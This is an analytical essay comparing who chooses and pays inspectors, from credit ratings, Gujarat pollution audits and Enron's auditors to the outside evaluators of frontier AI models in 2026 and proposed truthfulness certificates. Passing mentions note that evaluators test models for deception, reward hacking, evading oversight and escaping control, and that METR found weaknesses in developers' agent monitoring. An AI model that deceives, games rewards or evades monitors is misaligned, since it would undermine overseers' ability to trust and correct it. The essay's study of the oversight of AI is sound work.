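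In March 2026 the SEC questioned whether Egan-Jones had the money and management "to consistently produce credit ratings with integrity", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *SEC Questions Egan-Jones Over Bid to Again Rate Government Debt* (2026). The firm's size might be a concern because it has few analysts for the number of ratings it maintains. At the end of 2023 it reported 20 analysts and 14,249 outstanding ratings, or about 710 per analyst, compared with about 127 at KBRA. This is only a crude guide to how much care each rating receives, because one company can have many rated bonds. Egan defended the firm's resources in a letter, according to Alternative Credit Investor's *Egan-Jones defends resources after SEC questions ratings ability* (2026).

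The same week, the SEC (2026) turned down another request, for a temporary exemption from the rule that bars an agency from rating securities for a client that supplied 10 percent or more of its net revenue in the previous financial year. Egan-Jones had sought the exemption after a client asked it for an unusually large number of ratings in November 2025. The firm publicly criticised the refusal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Egan-Jones Criticizes SEC Over Client Concentration Limits* (2026).

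The limit addresses dependence on a single client more directly than most of the reforms do, but it is much harder on small firms. Based on S&P's 2023 revenue, a client would have to pay it about $330 million a year to reach the limit, while one big order could be enough at a small agency. The SEC had earlier given KBRA a temporary exemption. A regulator that wants new competitors therefore has to let them depend somewhat on large clients while they grow. Egan-Jones was asking for the same allowance after three decades in business.

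On 12 August 2026 the SEC refused Egan-Jones's application to rate asset-backed and government securities. Egan-Jones (2026) replied that it had sought the two licences at clients' request and expected to be able to address any concerns. The decision did not affect its registration to rate companies, banks and insurers, or the NAIC's recognition of its ratings, so insurers can still use them to calculate their capital.

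## What happens when someone else pays the inspector?

None of the reforms after 2008 stopped arrangers from choosing which agencies rate their deals, so the ratings market offers little evidence of what would happen if they lost that choice. Other kinds of inspection offer more evidence. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that stopped plants from choosing and paying their own pollution auditors.

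### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm, which was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and send the results to the state regulator. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, and a firm could lose its licence for a false report. A firm also had to leave a plant after three years in a row. This limit is a form of rotation, like Europe's rule for resecuritisations, but it does little good if a firm that leaves one plant still wants other plants to see it as lenient.

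Plants and auditors said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200). Taking and analysing the samples at a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so evidently many auditors were not doing all the work. The regulator thought the reports unreliable and gave them only a cursory review.

The experiment covered all 473 plants that came under this audit rule in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. For 2009 and 2010, Duflo and colleagues put 233 plants, picked at random, under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes, and each had a weakness that the others were meant to cover:

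| Change | How it worked | Why it might fail alone |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The researchers picked the auditor, and the plant had to accept it | If the fee is too low to pay for sampling, the auditor may still invent readings |
| Central payment | The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool | A plant that chooses its auditor can still look for a lenient one |
| Back-checks | Engineering colleges repeated 20 percent of the readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks | An auditor who wants plants to rehire it still gains from being lenient |
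| Pay for accuracy (second year only) | The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the rest 35,000 | Without back-checks, nobody can tell who was accurate |

The most accurate auditors earned 17,500 rupees more per audit than the least accurate. Under the old rules, a plant could buy an entire report for only 10,000 to 15,000 rupees.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked some plants that were still under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported 7 percent of these plants as over the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59 percent were. The colleges also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported. This makes sense if many auditors wrote down a number just below the limit, whether the plant was dirty or clean.

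| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| False reports of compliance, all pollutants | 29% | 5% |

"Just below" means between 75 and 100 percent of the limit. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, although the first two rows show that some auditors still made up particle readings.

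In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant under the new rules. Each firm had the same people, training and equipment in both cases, so the difference came from the terms of their work and not from honest firms being keener to work under the new rules.

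About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at the others. Most of the improvement was in waste water, and nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. This is because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

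The size of this improvement is less certain than the fall in false reports. Part of it comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. When the researchers capped the top 1 percent of readings, the difference shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They roughly estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300.

### Which of the four changes worked?

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package because 473 plants were too few to test each change separately. They have some weaker evidence on two of them. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules fell gradually during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began. The plants were getting cleaner overall, so the jump probably means that auditors had become more truthful. But the researchers also reassigned auditors for the second year and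 showed them how accurate their first-year readings had been, and either change could have made them more careful.

Even under the old rules, when plants chose and paid their auditors, auditors' reports became more accurate after one of their client plants had received a back-check. So the possibility of a check alone seems to have had some effect, though Duflo and colleagues call this result tentative.

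The experiment also lasted only two years. Over a longer period, the colleges might have started to collude with the auditors they checked. And pollution is easy to measure again a few days later, whereas a AAA rating on a pool of mortgages may take years to prove wrong.

### Customers who choose their inspector

Plants under Gujarat's old rules chose their auditors and bargained over the fee. Vehicle inspections in New York State come close to separating the two, because drivers choose the garage but the price is fixed. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages there in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed.

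A garage has good reason to keep its customers, because loyal ones come back for servicing and repairs. New garages, which had few regular customers, were the most lenient inspectors when they faced competition. Garages whose customers were unlikely to leave responded less to their rivals.

Bennett and colleagues found that competition increased leniency more for cars whose results were easier to manipulate. Cars built before 1996 took a tailpipe test, which a mechanic could defeat by testing a different car, while newer ones had an onboard computer that recorded faults. Even if areas with many garages had cleaner cars, that would not explain why competition had a larger effect on the older ones.

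Tougher standards do not solve the problem either. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder found that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately. Some owners may have repaired their cars in time, but far fewer results fell just above the limit than just below it, much like the auditors' readings in Gujarat.

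A fixed fee therefore gives little protection if the customer can go elsewhere. It may even encourage leniency, since a new garage that cannot offer a discount has to attract customers another way. Becker and Milbourn found that growing competition from Fitch similarly made bond ratings more lenient.

Factory audits give more direct evidence on whether it matters who pays. Multinational companies use private auditors to look for dangerous or illegal conditions at their suppliers. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid than when the buyer did. Suppliers that pay for their own audits might be better run, so who pays may not explain all of the difference.

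They also found that auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had visited before. Familiarity can make an auditor lenient even when the factory does not pay. Harvard Business School's *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring* summarises a review in which Short and Toffel found a similar pattern across many kinds of inspection. Monitors tended to be more lenient if they had a long relationship with the client, faced more competition or could sell the client other services.

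### A board to assign rating agencies

In 2010 Congress came close to trying a system in which credit rating agencies would be assigned to issuers. Senators Al Franken, a Minnesota Democrat, and Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican, proposed a Credit Rating Agency Board for structured securities, and the Senate included it in its version of the Dodd-Frank bill.

The SEC's *Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2011) reproduces the plan. An issuer would have to request its first rating from the board rather than from an agency, and the board would choose the agency by lottery, rotation or some other method that ignored the issuer's preference. Investor representatives would hold most of the board's seats. The board would review each agency's record at least once a year and could give more work to those that performed well. Issuers would still pay a "reasonable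 fee" and could buy further ratings once they had the assigned one.

S&P lost the Mizuho deal to Moody's in 2004. If a board had assigned the deal to S&P, S&P would have kept the fee despite requiring a larger cushion, and the arranger could not have punished it by taking the next deal elsewhere. The arranger could still have bought a second, more generous rating from Moody's, but investors would have seen both.

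The final act weakened the plan. Section 939F ordered the SEC to study it within two years and then set up an assignment system, using the Senate's design unless it found a better one. But the SEC had to set up a system only "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate", so it could decide that none was necessary.

SEC staff published the study in December 2012. According to the law firm Orrick, it set out the costs and benefits of three options: an assignment system, changes to the rule that lets rival agencies see a deal's data, and other ways of paying agencies. It recommended a roundtable, which the SEC held in May 2013. In a Senate speech that July, Franken complained that the SEC had still proposed no meaningful reform. He added that the data-sharing rule had produced only one or two ratings by the time of the study. The SEC never set up the board.

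Supporters argued that assignment would stop ratings shopping and give smaller agencies a chance to prove themselves. Jules Kroll, the head of KBRA, a smaller agency that would have gained business from assignment, said at the roundtable that the big three were "selling themselves out, just as they did before". S&P, which stood to lose business, warned that a government system could create uncertainty and disrupt the flow of capital.

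The SEC had raised more specific doubts when it asked for comments. An agency sure of its share of deals might charge too much or stop trying to improve. A board might also choose worse than arrangers, who may know which agencies understand an unusual security. Investors might take an assigned rating as a government endorsement, although the Senate's text required a disclaimer to prevent this.

Measuring the agencies' performance would have been harder. Few highly rated mortgage securities defaulted while house prices were rising, so in 2006 a board could not have used defaults to tell a strict agency from a lax one. The plan would have let the board rely on investor feedback instead, but many investors wanted high ratings because of the capital rules they faced. Assignment also would not have helped with errors that all the agencies shared, such as their assumptions about how likely mortgage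 securities were to default together.

*How the Threat of Holding Credit Rating Agencies Liable* (De Bruyne, 2015) describes a variant that relies more on checking. The issuer would choose the agency, but two other agencies would review its analysis, and a board would cut the rating by one step if either reviewer found the analysis unreasonable. Reviewers might have objected when S&P gave CDOs larger AAA tranches than its own model supported. They would probably have accepted the model itself, because their own models relied on similar assumptions.

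### Company auditors after Enron

Companies also choose and pay the accountants who audit their books. The American energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and losses in a network of partnerships. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work.

Andersen's staff then destroyed Enron documents, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and almost all its staff. The firm's reputation was worth far more than Enron's fees, which were less than 1 percent of its worldwide revenue. But the partners who decided what to tell Enron worked in Houston, where Enron was their most important client. A firm with much to lose can still fail if the people deciding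 have different priorities.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Companies still pay their auditors, but a committee of independent directors, rather than the managers, must hire them. The act also bars auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and requires the lead partner on each audit to change every five years. Three former SEC chairmen also wanted companies to change audit firms periodically, according to Duflo and colleagues, but Congress did not require it.

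The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit body under the SEC's supervision that inspects audit firms and can fine them. Public companies pay most of the levy that funds it, so audit firms cannot reward it for leniency. PCAOB inspectors reopen selected audits and judge whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. The SEC's examiners have no power to review credit ratings in this way.

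Inspections seem to have improved audits. Some foreign governments would not let the PCAOB inspect their audit firms, so Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors were open to inspection with those whose auditors were not. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a company might not survive and more often reported serious weaknesses in its financial controls. Countries that refused inspections may differ in other ways, but Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett (2020) found a compatible result when they studied the gradual introduction of inspections. Share prices reacted more strongly to earnings surprises once inspections began, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more.

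Inspections work less well when auditors know what inspectors will look at. Staff at KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect and reworked some of the files beforehand. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle SEC charges over this and over cheating in staff training exams. Gujarat's back-checks avoided this problem because they were unannounced.

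### Selection, payment and checking

Who pays the inspector seems to matter less than who chooses the inspector. New York drivers pay a fixed price, and insurers that order private ratings are investors rather than issuers, yet both can get lenient results because they can switch to another inspector or rating agency. The fee still has to cover the cost of the work, which it often did not under Gujarat's old rules, and it should not depend on the result.

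It is less clear whether taking away the client's choice of auditor would be enough. No study here tested assignment without checks, and an assigned auditor who expects no check can take the fee and invent the readings. The PCAOB's inspections suggest that checks have some effect even where clients still choose and pay their auditors. But those auditors still have a commercial reason to please the client, which they must weigh against the risk of getting caught. Gujarat's reform both assigned auditors and checked their work, which is probably why it achieved so much.

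It also had two advantages that changing the rules cannot provide. A second reading could show within weeks whether an auditor had told the truth, and the regulator was willing to cut off a plant's electricity if the results were bad enough.

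## Who checks AI systems in 2026, and who pays them?

AI developers in 2026 mostly choose who examines their systems, as factories in Gujarat did under the old audit rules. Some of the best-known assessors refuse developers' money but still depend on them for internal records, free computing power and early access to unreleased models. A developer can withhold these as easily as a factory could hire another auditor.

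Developers also do most of the testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* examined 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks. Developers ran 68 percent of these evaluations internally. The other 166 or so average a little over two per card. The same few outside evaluators appear in several developers' cards, and some receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate.

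*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of the most capable models. METR, a nonprofit that studies AI agents, had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour, had 15 to 20. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year.

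### Safety, security, compliance and truthfulness

A safety assessor examines whether a model could cause serious harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control. A security auditor looks for ways an intruder could steal the model or its users' data. A compliance auditor checks whether a developer follows its own policies or the law. An assessor of truthfulness would measure how often a system's statements are false.

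Outside assessors with privileged access do little work on truthfulness. According to Brundage and colleagues, these assessors concentrate on biological, chemical, nuclear and computer-security risks, and on deception. OpenAI similarly reports that outsiders tested GPT-5's ability to work alone for long periods, deceive and evade oversight, plan laboratory work and attack computer systems.

Tests for deception come closest to measuring truthfulness, but they would miss many false statements because they check whether a model misleads people despite having the right information. A model that confidently gives the wrong dose of a medicine because its information is wrong could pass them all. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover this kind of error too, and mention false medical information as an example.

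The assessors describe their work as specialised. METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a search for models that try to subvert the methods meant to align or control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* covers a review of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well on a task without doing what its designers wanted). Businesses can also buy SOC 2, an accountant's examination of how a company protects data, and AIUC-1, a newer certificate for AI agents.

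| Assessor or certificate | Main subject | Would it catch a confident factual error? |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Loss of control over AI agents | Not usually |
| Apollo Research | Models that undermine oversight | Not usually |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's tests for deception and manipulation | Not usually |
| SOC 2 | Protection of data and systems | No |
| AIUC-1 | Security, safety and reliability of AI agents | Sometimes |

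### Money, computing and donations

METR has not accepted funding from AI companies. It relies on donations, but declines any made by, or at the direction of, employees of the leading developers. It also has a small contract with the European AI Office. However, it uses what it calls "significant free tokens" from developers. Tokens are the small pieces of text by which developers charge for using their models, so these amount to free computing credits.

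METR could probably keep operating without the credits. In August 2026 it reported in its *Updates* about $71 million in new commitments over six months, enough to pay for a good deal of testing on models already on sale. But that money would not let it test an unreleased model against the developer's wishes.

Donors have preferences too. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources provides much of the money, a greater concentration than chance would produce. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) warns of ideological as well as industry capture. A donor who fears AI might prefer alarming findings, much as an issuer prefers reassuring ones. That bias would not help a developer sell a bad product, but it could make the findings less accurate.

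Apollo Research argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators deserve fair compensation, and it generally asks clients to pay the market price. It refuses fees that depend on the outcome, as well as separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a company may not help evaluate it.

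These rules are stricter than the rating agencies' practice before 2008, when most of the fee usually depended on the deal closing. They do not remove the wish to win the next contract, which made New York garages lenient even when the price was fixed. Apollo also sells a monitoring product called Watcher. Apollo's published norms cover grants and investments but do not mention selling other products to the companies it evaluates. Selling such products is one of the conditions under which Short and Toffel found inspectors to be more lenient.

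Some evaluators have tried to set common rules. METR, Transluce and six other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes the minimum conditions the forum proposed, which cover access to models, pay that depends on results, and when an evaluator should step aside. The forum cannot make developers accept these conditions. Its members could refuse to work on worse terms, but a developer could then look for an evaluator outside the forum.

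### Assessors inside the companies

In September 2026, under public and political pressure, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their offices with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic would pay the first partner it announced. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would lead tests of Anthropic's models and safeguards. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work.

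Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture was already the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better than paying the evaluator directly, but said neither existed yet.

The money is minor for Accenture as a whole. Even if Anthropic's entire $1 billion went to Accenture as fees, $200 million a year would be about 0.3 percent of Accenture's roughly $70 billion in revenue. But the evaluators work for Faculty, which is far smaller and could come to depend on this one client, as Arthur Andersen's Houston partners did on Enron.

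On 15 October Anthropic announced a second arrangement, with METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six received company equipment, office space, and internal tools much like those Anthropic's own risk assessors use. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents this as a way to close the gap between what outsiders and insiders know. It adds that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

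Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was redacted.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. The assessors write their own reports, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

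Transluce published its terms with OpenAI in unusual detail. Its staff have six weeks on site from early December, with access to a handful of models and selected internal tests. OpenAI approves each staff member and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
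| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | A handful of models and selected records |
| Payment to the assessor | None | None, but OpenAI pays for computing |
| What the developer may redact | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the assessor may say about redactions | Whether it thinks they were justified | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

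OpenAI's power to redact looks much broader, because nearly everything an embedded assessor learns is non-public. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will study at least one. Transluce will give the complete report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone other than the company's managers will see what is withheld from the public.

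OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the partners credible and the work valuable, but says the pilot falls short of Altman's promise. OpenAI and Transluce plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, so the pilot may be a first step towards the access Altman promised.

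Delays are harder to judge than redactions. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. That is sensible for a security flaw, which criminals could use as soon as they read about it. It would be less sensible for a test of truthfulness, because a developer could correct the particular false answers that the assessor found and leave the model just as unreliable on other questions.

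Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months and has secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI declined. Buyers of mortgage securities had no comparable disclosures before 2008. Readers who know that an assessor never saw a model's training records can at least discount its conclusions.

### Certificates that companies buy

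Commercial certificates are closer to credit ratings, because the company that wants one pays for it and shows it to customers. In a SOC 2 examination, an accounting firm checks a company's controls over its data and systems against criteria published by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The security criteria are compulsory, and the company chooses whether to add others, such as privacy or the reliability of its processing.

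Brundage and colleagues describe this kind of conventional security audit, which some leading AI developers already use, as mature. They consider audits of risks specific to AI, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), far less developed. A clean SOC 2 report is some evidence that a chatbot's owner looks after customer data, but no evidence that the chatbot's answers are true.

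The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, wrote AIUC-1 to fill part of that gap. The standard is for AI agents, such as one that answers a retailer's customers, and covers security, safety and reliability. It includes outside tests for made-up answers, so it is the closest of the assessments described here to a truthfulness certificate. Companies can now pair it with a SOC 2 examination so they don't have to gather the same security evidence twice.

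The pairing brings in accounting firms, which have professional rules and reputations to protect, but their clients usually choose and pay them. A buyer who sees the two certificates together may assume that the accountant has vouched for the agent's answers as well as its owner's handling of data.

The Underwriting Company has mixed incentives. It gains when more businesses adopt its standard, so it has a reason not to make the standard too hard to meet. But it also sells insurance against failures of AI agents, and an insurer loses money if it trusts a lenient certificate. The strength of this incentive to be strict depends on whether the Underwriting Company or another insurer behind it pays the claims.

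### What governments require

Most of this checking is voluntary, but Illinois has made some of it compulsory. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed on 6 July 2026, requires the developers it covers to be audited every year from 2028. The developer hires and pays the auditor, but the fee must not depend on the result, and the auditor can have no other financial tie to the developer.

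The ban on other ties rules out the kind of side business that Andersen had with Enron. If using a developer's products counts as a financial tie, the ban could also disqualify a firm in Accenture's position. But the developer still chooses its auditor, and an auditor that wants to be rehired the following year has a reason not to be the strictest available. The act has the developer pay, with two sensible limits on the fee, but does not go as far as Gujarat's random assignment of auditors.

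Compulsory audits will also change who checks AI systems. METR's policy on company money rules out accepting a fee for an Illinois audit, so commercial firms will probably do most of them. Developers will need the audit reports whether or not anyone learns much from them, which gives the reports something like a regulatory licence. In Gujarat, a similar demand led to cheap and unreliable audits.

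The federal government has relied on promises. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September 2026, companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Critics rightly complain that the accord does not define independence, though some of them sell audits and would gain from a definition that suited their own firms. Without a definition, Anthropic can count both Accenture, which it pays, and METR, which it does not pay, as independent. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as fulfilling the accord, although they offer less access than Altman had promised.

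The European Union goes further. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to undergo independent outside evaluations, but only if they can find qualified assessors, as Brundage and colleagues explain. The field has only a few hundred specialists, so a developer might search in good faith and find none. Signing is voluntary, and neither Meta nor the Chinese developers had signed by January 2026. Developers that sign and comply are presumed to be obeying the EU's AI Act.

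A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor may not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the year before the audit, and must promise not to sell any in the year after. No auditor may audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The audits check whether a platform meets its duties under the act, such as assessing the risks it creates, but do not certify that what the platform tells users is true.

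### Dependence on access

Brundage and colleagues describe how an unpaid assessor can come under pressure. Developers take part voluntarily and have most of the power over the terms, which are usually set in confidential, one-off contracts. An assessor that wants to see the next model therefore has a reason to avoid findings that might annoy the company. The whole field has the same problem, according to the 2026 paper on independent verification organisations, because it relies on the goodwill of a few companies.

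Staff of METR, Apollo, Transluce and the Underwriting Company helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*. Its account of the pressure on assessors to soften their conclusions is more credible because these staff know the contracts at first hand and have little to gain from admitting that assessors may give in. However, the paper offers no example of an assessor that did. One might also discount its case for more auditing, since their employers stand to gain from it.

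Developers sometimes refuse to have their models evaluated. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute. The refusal did not prevent Anthropic from working with other evaluators. If even a government body needs a developer's permission to test a model, a small nonprofit has little bargaining power.

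In the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models. In return for access, METR agreed that any company could withdraw midway and that each had to approve the release of its non-public information. The right to withdraw lets a company escape an unwelcome report, like an issuer that declines to publish a bad rating. METR did say, however, that apart from the exceptions it noted, it had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

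Assessors also have little time with a model before its release, rarely more than a few weeks and often only days. Some face tight limits on how many questions they can send, or find that the developer has changed the model during the test. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the lowest, where assessors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. Assessors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and nobody yet knows how to do that in practice.

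SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that METR works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with close personal ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit.

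Gyges is right about authority. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. The evidence that METR is lenient with developers is weaker. METR found new weaknesses in Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents in March 2026 and in OpenAI's in October, and said so publicly. But companies often want help finding such weaknesses, so a finding that threatened a product launch would be a harder test of METR's independence.

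### FrontierMath

The best-documented conflict of interest in AI testing so far involved FrontierMath, a set of very difficult unpublished math problems that the nonprofit research group Epoch AI released in November 2024. The following month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of the problems, while earlier models had solved less than 2 percent. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had funded the test and had access to most of the problems and solutions.

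Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Epoch said its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the time o3 launched, and admitted that it should have pushed harder to be open. It also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the problems, and that it was holding some problems back to check the results independently.

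The public version of o3 scored about 10 percent when Epoch tested it in April 2025. This does not show that OpenAI cheated, since the public model differed from the one in the December announcement and probably used less computing per problem. But readers of the original score could not have allowed for the sponsor's access to the answers, because outsiders did not know about it.

FrontierMath problems have definite answers, so Epoch had little room to grade its sponsor's models generously. The danger was that the sponsor could see the questions in advance. An assessor of truthfulness would run the same risk if it let a developer pay for its test questions.

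Epoch has since become more open. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists its work for OpenAI, including an audit of FrontierMath's data in 2026, and commits Epoch to disclosing sponsorship and data-access agreements with industry. Epoch also invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares as part of a diversified portfolio, according to the page. Epoch argues that this gives it more money for research when AI is advancing quickly and its work matters most. The investments also give Epoch, which measures AI progress, a small financial stake in how investors react to its findings.

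## Would paid certificates of AI truthfulness become inflated too?

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) sets out the most detailed plan for certifying truthfulness. It proposes that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. The standard applies to what a system states, whatever it believes, because beliefs are hard to inspect and a rule about them would reward a system for coming to believe falsehoods that were useful to it.

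They suggested two kinds of institution to enforce the standard. A certifier would test a whole system before release, and an adjudicator would later rule on individual statements that people challenged. Suppose a shop's chatbot tells customers that a hat blocks almost all ultraviolet light, when it blocks only one type. The adjudicator would first establish that the claim was false and then ask whether similar AI systems would have done better. If nearly all would have, the falsehood would count as negligent, and the shop might face a penalty or lose its certificate.

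Certifiers and adjudicators cover each other's weaknesses. A certifier can examine a system before it misleads anyone, but its questions may not resemble those of real customers. An adjudicator sees real conversations, but only those that someone has recorded and challenged.

None of the main assessors working in 2026 issues a certificate of this kind. The nearest is AIUC-1, the commercial standard for AI agents.

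Evans and colleagues worried that someone might capture the institutions that decide what is true, though they had politics in mind more than fees. For example, a governing party might appoint sympathetic judges, and later judges might follow their rulings. They thought several bodies might be safer than one, because no single group could then control all of them, but they admitted that with more bodies, some group is more likely to capture at least one. If each of four bodies independently has a 10 percent chance of being captured, the chance that at least one is captured is 34 percent.

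That risk is tolerable if the other three bodies can publicly contradict the captured one. It is more serious if developers choose their certifier, because they can all go to the lenient one. Evans and colleagues also suggested that private certifiers might be more efficient, partly because they would compete. But competition made New York's garages more lenient, so it might lower certifiers' standards as well as their costs.

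### Ratings and certificates compared

| | Mortgage ratings before 2008 | Truthfulness certificates, if developers pay |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | A few banks brought most of the deals | A few developers make the leading models, but many smaller firms build products on them |
| Who chooses the judge | The arranger | The developer, unless a law says otherwise |
| Fee | Mostly due only if the deal closed with the agency's rating | Could be the same whether the model passes or fails |
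| Complexity | Thousands of loans, often in two layers of securities | Low for short factual questions, high for long conversations |
| Legal privileges | Lower capital requirements and permission to invest | None yet, but purchasing rules could create them |
| Time until errors show | Years | Minutes for a plain fact, perhaps never for a disputed claim |

The fee is the easiest of these to fix. For its compulsory safety audits, Illinois has already banned fees that depend on the result. But a developer will want to display only a pass, so a certifier known for giving failing results would struggle to find new clients, even at a flat fee.

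Truthfulness certificates could gain legal privileges quickly. Brundage and colleagues want governments to make audits a condition of buying advanced AI, especially for health and defence. Their proposal covers safety and security, but a health service could reasonably ask for evidence of truthfulness too. That would give the certificate a regulatory licence.

A certifier would also control the difficulty of the questions, which is something like the cushion in a mortgage deal. A limit of 2 percent false answers is strict if the questions are about rare drug interactions and very lax if they are about capital cities. A certifier that wanted to please a developer could choose easier questions without changing the 2 percent limit stated on the certificate.

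### Passing by luck

Even with a fixed limit and fair questions, a model that exceeds the limit can pass by luck. Suppose a model gives false answers to 3 percent of questions and the limit is 2 percent. On a test of 200 questions, it passes if it makes four errors or fewer. It will make six on average, but will still pass 28 percent of the time.

If the developer hires four certifiers, each with its own questions, and shows only the best result, the model's chance of a pass rises to 73 percent. This practice, called rating shopping, works even though all four certifiers are honest. The last column of the table shows what happens if the certifiers must publish everything and buyers judge the model on all four tests together.

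| Questions in each test | Chance of passing with one certifier | With the best of four results | With all four results combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 28% | 73% | 5% |
| 500 | 11% | 39% | 0.4% |
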